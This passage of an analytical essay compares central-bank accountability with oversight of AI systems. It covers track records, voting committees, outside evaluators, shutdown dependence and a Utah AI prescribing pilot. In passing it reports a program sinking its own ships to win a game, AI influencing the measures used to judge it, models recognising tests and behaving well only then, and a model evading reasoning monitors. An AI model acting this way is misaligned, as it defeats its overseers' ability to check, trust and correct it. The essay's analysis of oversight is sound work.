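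His favourite warning is EURISKO, a 1980s AI program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which nobody had told it not to do, so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. He grants that humans make more mistakes than AI, but he worries that in rare cases a machine might do something no human would consider.

The record of 2021 partly supports him. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) found that machine-learning models missed the surge like everyone else, because decades of calm dominated their data. A simple statistical model also missed it, forecasting about 3.5% for 2021 when the outcome was 6.9%. When Stevanović corrected that model using its forecast errors from 1978 and 1979, it gave 6.8%. The choice of history mattered more than the sophistication of the method. But he chose those years knowing what had happened, and people with decades of experience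 mostly did not make that choice at the time, so AI's weakness with rare shocks does not mean human committees are good at handling them.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it. Central bankers are held accountable by having to publish their reasoning, having to answer questions and being at risk of losing their jobs. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with such an AI all three would fail together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the AI's performance for themselves.

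He sees a good track record as the most promising way to justify an AI's authority, since people can benefit from following advice they do not fully understand. They would still have to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. This is hard when the AI changes the world, and a very capable AI might also learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

The first difficulty also applies to central banks, since economists still disagree about what earlier rate rises would have done in 2021. The second difficulty is less serious where a separate statistical office measures the result, as it does for inflation. Rost's argument is strongest when an AI has broad powers, because its overseer might then have to rely on the AI's own report of whether it had done well.

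### What an AI system could copy from a central bank

A single numerical target would be a dangerous goal for an AI system, though an easy one to set. In the theory of inflation bias, the central banker who cares only about inflation causes the deepest recession after a shock. Human officials use judgement to handle trade-offs that their mandate leaves open. For an AI system, somebody would have to specify how much unemployment a faster return to 2% inflation justifies, or accept whatever the system infers. Legislatures have rarely specified this trade-off even for central banks.

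Rival forecasts are easier to arrange with AI than with people. A government could run several models on the same unresolved questions and compare their errors. It could also publish each model's forecast of what would happen under every interest rate being considered, which central banks seldom do. For tasks other than forecasting, the natural comparison is with a human professional handling similar cases.

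An AI system can publish reasons too. The problem has changed since 2023, when Danielsson wrote that AI could not explain itself. Today's models explain themselves readily, but the explanation may be untrue. In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's examples, a model forecast an interest rate of 5% for May 2006, supposedly using no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures in the request. The forecast was exactly right, and the model supported it with a fluent argument based on the 1990s. Readers cannot tell from that argument whether the model predicted the rate or remembered it.

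One advantage of AI over a committee is that outsiders could test a copy of the system on thousands of hypothetical cases, more than any human official could work through, and record how it would change interest rates in each.

The voting committee is the hardest feature of a central bank to reproduce with AI. If nine officials are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 90% of the time. If nine copies of one model are each right 70% of the time but make identical mistakes, voting doesn't improve their accuracy. Real committees fall between these two cases, since central bankers also made mistakes together in 2021.

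Danielsson thought no AI could match a group of people with different views of the world. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a team of AI agents can at least do better than a single agent. In July and August 2026 they tested a team made up of a coordinator, a researcher and an independent checker, all using the same model. The team scored 0.020 against −0.080 for the model alone, partly because its predictions were less extreme. But the test lasted only two months, and a checker using the same model is better at catching occasional slips than errors the model makes consistently. Using models from different companies should help, though much of their training text overlaps.

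Copies of an AI could also cause trouble outside the institution that uses it. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* argues that if supervisors and commercial banks all use similar AI, they will see the same risks at the same moment and try to sell the same assets. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

Outside review of AI companies has recently become more serious. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.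 The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This arrangement gives reviewers closer access than Bernanke had at the Bank of England, and the access continues after a single report. It shares the main weakness of his review, which is that the institution being examined chose the reviewers and agreed the terms. METR's presence at both companies also suggests that few qualified reviewers exist. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers.

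Finally, a legislature can always repeal an AI system's authority, but doing so may be difficult in practice. The VoxEU column describes a hypothetical Bank of England AI called BoB that works well on 999 days out of 1,000. People come to rely on it and stop preparing to manage without it. When it does something unacceptable on the remaining day, switching it off could endanger critical systems. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson 2025) repeats that a shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault. A central bank can lose its governor and keep running because its staff know the work. To be able to remove an AI in the same way, a government would have to pay people to stay in practice, perhaps by having them take over for a week every few months, which would use up some of the savings that made AI attractive.

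### Records that expire and tests that models recognise

The clearest problem with the comparison to central banks is how quickly language models are replaced. Eliseev and Seleznev observe that a popular ranking of the ten best language models rarely includes one more than two months old. At that pace, about a dozen generations of models would pass before a two-year inflation forecast could be checked. Even a decade of a central bank's longer forecasts covers only a few separate periods, but most of those forecasts come from an institution that changes slowly.

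A new model may be better on average and still fail where the old one did not. A government could require the same version for years and accept that it will fall behind newer ones. It could also judge the developer's process of building and testing models, much as people judge the Bank of England rather than its individual economists. This would need results from real use for each of several generations of models.

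Test results are less reliable, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a model with no observed failures is not thereby shown to be reliable across settings, and gives evaluation awareness as one reason for caution. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the November system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

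People also behave differently when they know someone is watching, as American rate-setters did after learning that their transcripts would become public. But the central bank record consists of real decisions rather than tests. If an AI system behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

The central bank precedent is also a weak guide to giving AI broad authority. Inflation is a single published number. An AI system running a welfare office would have to be fast, accurate, fair and cheap, and it could improve on one of these by neglecting another. It would be hard to meet Tucker's condition that a legislature can state a clear goal and monitor it. Splitting the work into narrow tasks would make each task easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide which goals matter more.

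### Utah's AI prescriber

A pilot in Utah that began on 5 October 2026 gives an AI system narrow authority and collects a record from real patients (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system, from Nolla Health, can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

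This is near the routine end of Danielsson's scale, with many similar cases and limited harm from most mistakes. We can calculate which failure rates the results from the first 500 patients could rule out. If each prescription independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

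| Cases with no failures | Highest failure rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect record over 500 patients is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 170. If the system treated 100,000 people, that rate would mean about 600 failures. A single failure among the 500 would raise the upper limit to about 0.9%. Whether such rates are acceptable depends on how often doctors fail with similar patients, so the pilot also needs a human benchmark.

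The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. They can see at once whether a prescription looks sensible, but acne treatments often take weeks or months to work. If the first 500 patients arrive quickly, oversight will loosen before anyone knows how most of them fared.

A short record is unlikely to include rare problems. If 1 patient in 10,000 has a dangerous disease that looks like acne, there is only a 5% chance that the first 500 patients will include one. The system may later misjudge every patient with the disease, whereas different doctors would probably not all make the same mistake. And if a manufacturer discovers that a common treatment is contaminated, the earlier record will not show how the system responds to such news, just as central banks' results in the calm 2010s gave little indication of how they would handle the inflation of 2021.

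The weekly sample may therefore matter more than the first 500 cases, because it continues as conditions change. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. A flaw that affects 1 patient in 100 has an 18% chance of appearing in a given week's sample and an 87% chance within ten weeks. By then it would have affected about 20 people. That may be tolerable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill. The sample would also help detect a decline in performance after a software update, but it would be safer to restart the count whenever the company replaces the model.
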